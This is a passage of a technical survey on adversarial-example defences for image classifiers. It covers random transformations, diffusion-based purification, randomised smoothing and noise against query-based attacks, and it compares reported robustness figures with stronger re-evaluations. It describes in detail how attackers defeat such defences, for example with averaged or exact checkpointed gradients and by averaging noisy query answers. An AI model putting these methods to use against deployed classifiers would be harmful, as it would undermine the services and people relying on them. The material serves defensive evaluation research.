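The 6.3% is for the tuned defence. The lowest figure in the paper for BaRT is 25.2%, but that came from an attack of only 40 steps, and the stronger attack needed more than 1,000 before its results levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy, which is real protection but less than the 45.3% of an adversarially trained network.

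### Does the attacker need to average?

Gao and colleagues reran five published attacks without EOT, so each step used a single random draw. They adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
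| Random removal of activations inside the network | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| An activation function that disrupts gradients | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A detector that adds noise to the query | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

With EOT, every attack had succeeded 100% of the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that EOT is unnecessary if the attacker takes more and smaller steps, although the attacks on two of the defences didn't need this change. The attack on resizing and padding worked with a fifth as many steps as the original, at the same step size. The third and fourth defences in the table act inside the network, so only three of the five transform the input.

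An ordinary attack works here because its successive steps already average over the random draws. In the earlier example, where one draw has the right sign 60% of the time, an attacker could take 30 small steps with one draw each instead of one step with 30 draws. The pixel would then end up on the right side of its starting point about 82% of the time and back where it started another 8%. EOT, which also computes 30 gradients, moves it the right way 91% of the time.

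EOT becomes worthwhile when the randomness is large. With noise of 0.50 on ImageNet photographs, an EOT attack using 100 steps of ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen answer 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 single-draw steps. Both attacks failed more often than they succeeded, but noise this large also greatly reduces accuracy on unattacked images.

More randomness therefore makes an attack take more computation. Sharad and colleagues found the same for the three random defences they broke, and suggest that randomness could still help where the attacker has to work in real time or make only very small changes. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. They are right for most services, because an attacker can prepare the image in advance, and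 even a 30,000-gradient attack takes only five minutes at 100 gradients a second.

### Defences that optimise each query

Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that run an optimisation for every query. The results are for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same model without the defence.

| What the defence does | Time per query | Reported | Retested | Base model |
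|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the image toward the model's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Moves the image to lower the model's confidence | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Moves the image until altered copies have similar features | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Solves a differential equation in a late layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Moves the image until a detector stops flagging it | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
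| Takes one step guided by a second network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adds offsets inside the network (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Moves the image until altered copies get similar scores | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The first five defences used base models that were already robust. None improved on its base model, and four made it worse. The next three added less than 6 percentage points to models with little or no robustness. Only the generative purifier added a lot, but it still fell well short of the robust base models, which need no extra computation per query.

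The first defence could not have helped, because moving an image toward the model's first answer makes the model more confident in that answer but doesn't change it. The reported gain arose entirely because the defence misled attacks that rely on confidence scores. A label-only attack was equally successful with and without the defence.

A default behaviour of AutoAttack inflated several other reported figures. The attack returns the original image when it fails to fool a model or when the model already misclassifies that image. Some designers ran AutoAttack on a robust base model and then fed the results to the defended one, so most of their "attacked" images were unchanged. The differential-equation defence scored 60.9% accuracy on this test, compared with 52.2% under a transfer attack that always returned a perturbed image.

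### Filters trained to disagree

Adding a network in front of a classifier gives an attacker something else to exploit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that denoising networks could make adversarially trained classifiers less robust to informed attackers. Denoising increased the average distance between an attacked image and the original from 7.5 to 18.7. One likely cause is that designers train denoisers on attacks against the classifier alone. Zhou and colleagues improved robustness by training denoisers on attacks against the denoiser and the classifier together, but this did not eliminate the problem.

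A more recent defence trains its filters to make the attacker's gradients inconsistent. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put four small filters in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier and use one of them, chosen at random, for each query. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training rewards right answers and penalises

[cosine of the angle between the gradients through two filters]²,

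which is 1 when the gradients line up and 0 when they are perpendicular. An owner needs labelled images and the classifier's gradients to train the filters, so the customer of an API could not do it.

Perpendicular gradients weaken an attack without stopping it. If the four gradients are equally long, an attacker can perturb the input along their sum, which affects each filter half as much as a perturbation of the same size aimed at that filter alone. Doubling the perturbation restores the full effect, as long as the loss is roughly linear. The theorem in the paper covers only perturbations computed on a single filter, so it does not cover this attack.

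Guesmi and Shafique give the attacker full access to the defence, a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps. These are their results for a ResNet:

| Defence | Attack | Benign accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | BPDA and EOT | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT | BPDA and EOT | 50.8% | 6.0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | BPDA and EOT | 84.7% | 60.2% | 58.7% |
| DRIFT | EOT | 84.7% | 53.8% | 50.1% |

The figure of about 60% overstates the protection, because EOT alone is the stronger attack. DRIFT's filters have ordinary gradients, which BPDA replaces with a cruder approximation. The 60.2% may not measure an attack on the whole defence. It equals, to two decimal places, the average result of another experiment in the paper, which tested attacks computed on one filter against the other three. The figures also match for two of the other three classifiers and differ by exactly ten points for the last one.

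The EOT attack was also weak. In the stated settings, it averages five draws at each step. If all filters are equally likely, five draws include all four only 23% of the time. An attacker could instead compute the gradients for all four filters. On a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, raising the number of draws from five to 20 cut accuracy from 57.6% to 38.6%. At 8/255, accuracy with 20 draws was 18.5%. Guesmi and Shafique give no 20-draw result for the ResNet, but a similar fall would put its accuracy near 35%.

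The paper reports checks showing that DRIFT's gradients neither vanish nor explode and that they correctly predict small changes in the loss. This makes shattered gradients unlikely, but it doesn't show that 40 steps are enough. The test set also appears to be small. The benign accuracies for JPEG and BaRT are all exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests 189 photographs and a margin of error of about 7 points.

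DRIFT seems harder to attack than JPEG or BaRT, but all these figures come from its designers. A better test would use all four gradients at every step and run for at least 1,000 steps.

### What an evaluation has to report

Athalye and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker can send queries and whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training method, training data and distribution of the random choices. Mixup Inference scored 63.4% against an attacker who didn't know about it. Reporting only that score would have suggested a gain of 21 points, when there was almost no gain against an attacker who did know.

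**Gradient budget.** A report should give the number of steps and the number of draws per step, and show that adding steps doesn't lower accuracy further. One of the 13 defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues combined several networks and initially kept 48% accuracy. Larger steps cut this to 26%, and running 250 of them cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image cut it to 7%, and a different kind of attack cut it to 0%.

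When researchers try several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 40%, not 70%.

The measured accuracy of a random defence depends on the number of draws behind each answer and on how success is defined. In the AutoAttack test of the tuned random defence, accuracy was 85.5% when averaged over repeated draws, but 77.3% when a single wrong answer during the attack counted as a failure. The stricter rule suits a service where an attacker needs to get through only once. Croce and colleagues also suggest fixing the random draws to see how much the randomness contributes. Doing so lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4% for the defence that compares the features of altered copies.

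Evaluators should run the same attack on the undefended base model, and preferably on an adversarially trained one too. The detector-guided purifier raised robust accuracy on a set of house-number photographs from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues obtained more than 40% on the same photographs with ordinary adversarial training.

On ImageNette, the tuned random defence classified 89.0% of unattacked images correctly, against 78.3% for an adversarially trained network. Under attack, the random defence classified 6.3% correctly and the adversarially trained network 37.1%. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when attacks make up more than 26% of queries. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an error on an unattacked image, that threshold falls to about 0.35%.

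## Can a generative model clean inputs better, and can it give a guarantee?

Unlike a fixed filter such as JPEG, a generative model learns from many examples what clean images look like. A defender can therefore use it to replace an attacked image with a similar one that resembles those examples. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published an early version, Defense-GAN, in 2018. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each query x, the defender searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and classifies G(z) instead of x.

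If G can generate only clean digits, its output can't contain the perturbation. But G also can't reproduce a genuine image it never learned to generate, and the attack by Athalye and colleagues partly broke the defence. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) attributes the poor record of such purifiers partly to weak generators, and replaces the generator with a diffusion model in a method called DiffPure.

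### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. Its developer adds a known amount of random noise to clean pictures, and the network learns to estimate what was added. To purify a query x, the defender first mixes it with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise.

Each noise value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The defender then runs the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time, until t is back at 0. The unchanged classifier labels the resulting picture.

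The choice of t determines how well this works. The table uses a standard schedule with 1,000 noise levels. Diffusion models usually scale colour values from −1 to 1, so a max-norm budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063.

| Noise level t | Picture multiplied by | Typical noise | Noise relative to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 2 times |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 5 times |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 20 times |

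At t = 30 the noise barely covers the perturbation, so much of the attack can survive. The noise at t = 300 hides so much of the picture that the denoiser has to invent details and may turn a cat into a dog. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied t over this range on CIFAR-10. Benign accuracy fell steadily as t increased, while robust accuracy rose until about t = 200 and then fell.

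Two theorems by Nie and colleagues describe the trade-off, but neither gives the best t. One shows that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images move closer together as t rises, but not how close they get. At t = 100, a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture is still about ten times as long as the typical noise in its direction. Anyone who knew the perturbation could still detect it almost every time, so the denoiser has to remove it.

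The other theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. The bound is smallest at t = 0, when the defender does nothing, so it limits how much damage purification can do but doesn't show that purification helps.

### What DiffPure achieved

Nie and colleagues used diffusion models trained by other researchers. They set t to 100 for max-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet. They attacked 512 images from each dataset with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. For comparison, the last column shows the most robust network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then robust accuracy.

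| Test | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 8/255 | 89.0% / 70.6% | 87.5% / 65.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 67.8% / 40.9% | 64.0% / 37.9% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, 4/255 | 73.6% / 43.2% | 66.5% / 35.5% |

DiffPure's advantage was larger against unfamiliar attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist max-norm changes kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the picture. DiffPure kept 70.0% against max-norm changes and 55.0% against the bending attack, since its training involved no attacks.

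In an experiment that should have caused more concern, the researchers replaced the paper's usual denoising steps, which include some fresh randomness, with deterministic ones. Benign accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They concluded that randomness protects the model, but later tests suggest instead that their attack worked properly only on the deterministic version.

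### Better gradients, lower figures

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient through every denoising step. The usual method stores the intermediate results of all 100 steps, which quickly fills a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This uses little memory, but numerical errors can build up.

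Lee and Kim avoided the adjoint method by using gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier. The copy adds the same amount of noise but removes it in far fewer steps, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly. Under PGD with 200 steps, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shortened copy. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test suite, was 63.6%, so that test also overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

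The BPDA attack, which uses a substitute gradient, did even worse, leaving accuracy at 81.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the usual substitute, the identity, suits a blur or JPEG filter but not a diffusion purifier, which makes larger, structured changes even to clean images.

Later attacks compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image at each denoising step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, report that this keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the running time. Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from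 the forward pass, which corrupted the gradient and made the defence look stronger than it was.

The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, always at 8/255. The classifiers and test samples differ slightly between rows.

| Evaluation | Gradient | How the answer is scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened copy | One purification | 46.8% |
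| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any failure counts | 17.2% |

*ADBM* (2024) also used exact gradients and got 45.8% with random denoising steps and 41.2% with deterministic ones. This gap is 4.6 points, compared with 31 in the original experiment.

Randomness still matters, because even the deterministic version begins by adding random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker every random draw in advance and concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this conclusion with maps of purifier behaviour, which show that purification rarely restores the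 original image and mostly smooths the perturbation into a weaker one.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

The last two rows of the table come from the same attack and differ only in scoring. To get 17.2%, Kassis and colleagues purified the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and counted the attack as successful if any purification led to a wrong answer. The attacker therefore had up to 1,000 chances per image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) had already argued that testing a single purification understates the risk from attackers who resubmit an image.

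Du and colleagues object that stopping an attack at the first random purification that fails overstates the attack's strength. They instead save the final attacked image and test it on fresh purifications. Results from single purifications were unreliable in their tests, where three runs on the same 60 images gave robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%.

The right measure depends on the service. A spam filter that purifies each message once and allows unlimited retries is closer to the 17% case. A service that takes a vote is closer to 40%, where the two groups nearly agree. Both figures are well below the adversarially trained network's 65%.

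On ImageNet, at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack as 22% with ResNet-50 and 34% with a wider network, using 100 photographs. Kassis and colleagues measured 30% for the wider network with majority voting. Adversarially trained versions of these networks had scored about 38% and 39% in the DiffPure paper's comparison. DiffPure does better against perturbations with a small Euclidean (ℓ2) length. On CIFAR-10, it kept 78% accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is less than a third of the length of a full 8/255 perturbation.

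The purifier adds a weakness because the denoiser is also a neural network. An attacker with exact gradients can look for an image that the denoiser will turn into a convincing member of the wrong class. Kassis and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient attack does this without any special design. The attacker changes only the image, which changes the output of every later step. The denoiser's stored weights stay fixed, although the theorem is phrased as if the attacker optimises them.

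They also built an attack that makes broad, smooth changes, which random noise hides poorly. The attack limits these changes with a measure of visual similarity instead of a max-norm budget. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a majority vote to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. An adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did no better, with 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Studies disagree on whether adding a purifier to an adversarially trained network helps against ordinary max-norm attacks. Nie and colleagues, who attacked using adjoint gradients, found that it helps. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that it hurts. One adversarially trained network kept 69.0% accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier at t = 100, and 53.0% at t = 200. Lee and Kim's later result is more credible, because a weak attack on the purifier would have hidden the damage.

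### Newer purifiers

Designers have tried to keep more of the original picture while removing the attack. The purifier GDMP steers each denoising step back towards the query. In tests by Lee and Kim, steering by structural similarity raised benign accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but cut robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. The steering restores the attack along with the picture, much as invariance removed the protection in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

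Lee and Kim then designed their own purifier, which runs eight rounds and adds more noise in the later ones. Averaged over ten runs, it reached 90.2% benign and 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 66.0% robust accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, their purifier did slightly better than adversarial training, with 42.2% against 39.1%.

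*LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) also uses many light rounds, for example 24 rounds of 20 steps each. For large perturbations, it first simplifies the image with a tensor decomposition, which keeps the main patterns and discards the rest. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks* compares excessive denoising to scrubbing a photo until it loses clarity.

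A bound in the paper shows why light rounds lose less detail. If pixel values follow a standard normal distribution, the unavoidable squared error from one round at level t is 1 − a_t. A single round at t = 480 gives an error of 0.90. Twenty-four rounds at t = 20 use the same 480 steps, but their errors add up to 0.14. They also add much less noise than the single round, about as much as one round at t = 117, which is close to DiffPure's setting. The bound therefore favours LoRID over a single round at a level nobody would use, and is little evidence of whether LoRID beats DiffPure.

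Zollicoffer and colleagues report 84.2% benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this setting, with robust accuracy of 59.1% in one table and 54.1% in another. Either robust figure would improve on DiffPure, but both were measured with AutoAttack, under which DiffPure scored 17 points higher than it did under PGD. The ImageNet result, 56.5%, was computed with gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier. Testing still took several weeks on multiple nodes of a supercomputer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

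Stronger tests have removed most of the protection from two other designs:

- MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the query only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. An attack has to differentiate the guidance, which is itself a gradient, and standard software switches this off by default. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7% when any failure counted.
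- A purifier based on an energy function, which gives lower values to more natural-looking images, takes 1,500 small random steps towards lower energy. Its accuracy fell from 54.9% under BPDA to 6.1% when Du and colleagues used exact gradients.

*TARO* (2026) presents a purifier that runs an optimisation for each query. It makes the same point about missing gradients and includes those gradients in its evaluation. Other recent work still relies on approximations. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives each image its own noise level and tests the idea with gradients from a substitute process. *NADD* (2026) uses approximate gradients where exact ones need too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and uses BPDA for its white-box tests. DiffPure kept 86% accuracy under BPDA in tests by Du and colleagues, so high accuracy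 under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness unless the purifier changes images very little.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents view, using exact gradients and checks on the attack. Running the attack longer, with a restart, lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the shorter attack had made the second look more robust than it was. At a perturbation budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. That budget is enough to turn the whole page grey, so the remaining accuracy reflects either lucky guesses or an attack that was still too weak.

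A purifier also has to suit the owner's images. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Benign accuracy was 82.8%, but robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Some denoising defenses also require retraining the classifier. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) trains a denoiser on attacked images and then retrains the classifier on the denoiser's output.

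### Seconds per image

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on a V100, an older data-centre graphics card, with one image at a time:

| Dataset | No defence | t = 50 | t = 100 | t = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 s | 5.1 s | 10.6 s | 15.4 s |
| ImageNet | 0.062 s | 5.6 s | 11.1 s | 17.1 s |

At the ImageNet setting of t = 150, DiffPure takes 276 times as long as the classifier alone. Nie and colleagues say this rules out real-time use. If time is a fair measure of computation, DiffPure would use more total computation than adversarial retraining after about 13 million queries in the earlier break-even example.

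Each denoising step takes about 0.1 seconds at these rates. The eight-round purifier of Lee and Kim uses 470 steps and repeats them ten times, which would take about eight minutes per picture if the runs were sequential. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that LoRID runs 2.3 times as fast as DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 times as fast on ImageNet. Dividing the V100 timings by those ratios gives about four or five seconds for LoRID.

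Using fewer steps saves much more time. In *ADBM*, a single deterministic step gave 91.8% benign and 41.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as 100 such steps. That would take about 0.16 seconds on the V100, three times as long as running the model without a defence. With random steps, however, benign accuracy falls from 90.5% with 100 steps to 17.6% with one.

### Turning a vote into a guarantee

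Testing a model against attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but randomised smoothing gives a lower bound that holds for any attack up to a given size. The method makes many copies of the query, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each, and returns the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the query without changing that answer.

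Let p be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the top answer. All the other answers together then have a share of at most 1 − p. The vote can't change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives the top answer on 99% of noisy copies. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation, 2.326 standard deviations of the noise from the input. A perturbation of length 0.5 brings the boundary one standard deviation closer and lowers the share of copies that get the top answer to Φ(1.326), or 91%. At length 1 the share is 63%, and at 1.16 it reaches 50%, where another answer could win. With any other boundary, the share falls no faster. The proof doesn't depend on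 the classifier's gradients or the attacker's method, so hidden gradients can't inflate the result.

The defender can't know the true share, but can estimate a lower bound from samples. If all n copies get the same answer and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), so it takes 688 unanimous copies for the bound to reach 0.99. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of 1.60 and 100,000 certify 1.91, so using ten times as many copies increases the radius by only about a fifth. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

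### Certifying an unmodified classifier

Smoothing works only if the classifier recognises noisy images, and ordinary networks mostly don't. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images, so the defence again requires retraining. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, meaning that the vote classified 49% of photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

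Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser D in front of an unmodified classifier. Each vote is then

f(D(x + σ · noise)).

The theorem holds for any function inside the vote, so it applies to D and f together without a new proof. For a ResNet-50 at the same radius, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy was 31% when the researchers trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's internals, a method that would suit a customer who uses a model through an API.

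Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing. Apart from a change of scale, the noisy query x + σ · noise is the same as x_t at the matching noise level. For σ = 0.5, the matching level has a_t = 0.5, which is about t = 260 on the schedule above. They ran the denoiser once per copy instead of removing the noise step by step. On ImageNet they reached 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, more than Cohen and colleagues achieved with retraining. Part of the gain came from a much stronger classifier. Because the method leaves the classifier unmodified, the owner can use the best one available.

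The computation is heavy. On a V100, one denoising step and one classification together take about 0.18 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Processing 688 copies one after another would take two minutes, and 100,000 would take nearly five hours. Newer cards and large batches shorten this considerably, but the defender still has to process every copy.

The radius is also small for large images. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by only a third of one step on the 255-step colour scale. The usual ImageNet attack budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of length 6.1, about 12 times as long. The certified 71% therefore can't be compared directly with the 22% to 34% that DiffPure kept under attack. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers every max-norm change up to about 5/255.

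Kassis and colleagues set certificates aside for these reasons, noting that an attack can exceed the certified radius and still be imperceptible. A slight rotation or a smooth shift in brightness can move an image a large Euclidean distance without anyone noticing. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the vote is wrong on the original photograph, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for every image within the radius. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that the noise needed for a larger radius can also erase small classes.

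The noise also has to be unpredictable. Lucas and colleagues suggest resetting the random number generator before every prediction for consistency. An attacker who knows the starting value can then tailor the perturbation to the exact noise the service will add, a case the proof doesn't cover.

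## Does randomness help against an attacker who can only send queries?

Most commercial services keep their weights private, so an attacker can learn about the model only from its answers. Random transformations did badly against attackers who could compute gradients, but they do better against attackers limited to queries because noise makes each answer slightly unreliable. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) describes noise too weak to stop white-box attacks as surprisingly effective against query attacks. The protection is partial and shrinks as the attacker sends more queries.

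### Comparing two answers

A score-based attack tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. To lower the margin, the attacker makes a small change to the image, sends both versions to the model, and compares their margins.

Random-search attacks keep a change if it lowers the margin and discard it otherwise. The strongest of these in most tests is Square Attack, which alters square patches at random positions. Other attacks estimate the gradient. They pick a random direction u and a small step μ, compute

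[margin(x + μu) − margin(x)] / μ × u,

and average the results over several directions. Directions that change the margin a lot get more weight, so the average points roughly along the gradient. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, ran Square Attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier. It succeeded every time, after 77 queries on average.

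### What a noisy answer costs the attacker

Suppose the service adds fresh noise to every query. The attacker now compares margin(x + μu + νv₁) with margin(x + νv₂), where v₁ and v₂ are independent random draws and ν sets their size. The difference mixes the effects of the attacker's change, μu, and the two draws.

In the toy model with 100 inputs, nudging one value by 0.01 moves the score by 0.01. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every value, each score has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √100 = 0.05. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071, about seven times the 0.01 change the attacker is trying to detect, so a single comparison gives the correct direction of the change only 56% of the time.

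Averaging n pairs of answers divides the noise by √n. It equals the signal when 0.071/√n = 0.01, which takes 50 pairs, or 100 queries. The comparison is then right 84% of the time, and reaching 98% takes 200 pairs. If σ is the noise in each answer and Δ is the effect of the change, signal equals noise at

n = 2(σ/Δ)².

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries the attacker needs, but the attacker can respond by making bigger changes to the input. A change with five times the effect needs only two pairs of queries. In the toy model, moving each of the 100 values up or down by 0.01 in a random pattern typically shifts the score by 0.1, twice the noise in one answer. With just over 100 well-chosen patterns, the attacker can learn about 98% of the signs of the weights. Even without noise, the attacker needed 101 queries.

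In real networks, the effects of large changes don't add up so neatly. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 gave almost no protection against a gradient-estimating attack whose steps were also 0.01. On ImageNet, though, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of two such attacks from 5% of images to about a quarter.

In their theorems, the outcome depends on the ratio ν/μ, which is consistent with the formula above. But the theorems give only an upper bound on how much the noise can slow or mislead an attacker. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound, which would guarantee that the noise slows the attacker by at least some amount.

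### Gaussian noise on the input

Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and a max-norm budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. They tuned each attack's step size and let the attack average up to ten answers. The table gives benign accuracy, then the share of Square Attack's attempts that failed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% / 2% | 74.9% / 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% / 12% | 73.0% / 10% |
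| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% / 38% | 71.2% / 15% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% / 50% | 61.6% / 16% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% / 73% | 58.2% / 39% |

Some of the failure rates are higher than the model's accuracy without an attack, so they must count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy across all ImageNet images is therefore only about 7% with light noise alone and 22% with the best combination.

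Noise did better against weaker attacks. One gradient-estimating attack failed on 54% of ImageNet images with light noise and 2% without it. An owner who tested only that attack would badly overrate the defence.

Averaging helped Square Attack even when the repeated queries counted toward the same 10,000-query limit. With noise of 0.02, averaging ten answers per comparison instead of using one cut the attack's failure rate from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. Two gradient-estimating attacks did slightly worse with averaging on ImageNet, because it left them fewer steps.

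### Random crops and rotations

In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (2025), Ali, Azad and colleagues, led from Birmingham City University, moved the pixels instead. They either cropped each image at random, keeping about 80% or more, and resized it, or rotated it by up to 10 degrees in either direction. Square Attack ran for 10,000 steps and averaged the model's answers to ten queries at each step, using 100,000 queries per image. Each table cell shows benign accuracy, then robust accuracy, for a ResNet-50.

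| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7% / 32.2% | 61.6% / 9.8% |
| With random noise | 87.8% / 53.5% | 56.7% / 18.1% |
| With random crop and resize | 88.1% / 53.5% | 59.9% / 27.5% |
| With random rotation | 88.7% / 54.4% | 59.1% / 25.6% |

Both networks were already adversarially trained, so the gains of 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet came from the noise itself. On CIFAR-10, rotation beat noise by only 0.9 percentage points. The advantage is much clearer on ImageNet, where cropping also reduced benign accuracy less, partly because the network had seen random crops in training.

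A separate test shows that the randomness matters. A smaller CIFAR-10 network kept 36.1% accuracy with no transformation and 49.8% with random rotation, against an attacker who averaged 50 answers. Rotating every image by exactly 10 degrees gave 26.6%, and rotating by exactly 1 degree gave 36.1%, the same as no transformation. A fixed rotation changes the function being attacked but adds no noise when the attacker compares answers.

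The gains also depend on voting. In the main tests, the attacker received scores from single random draws, but an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the combined answer from ten or more draws. When the smaller network answered from a single draw, noise raised robust accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.4%, and cropping lowered it to 26.4%. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts per picture will eventually get a draw that produces a wrong answer.

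A service that votes may also do the attacker's averaging. If it returns the average score of ten draws, the attacker can replace the 100,000 queries in these tests with 10,000 requests. Qin and colleagues had raised this objection to voting defences, and it is a good reason to test the whole service through the interface an attacker would use.

### Noise inside the network

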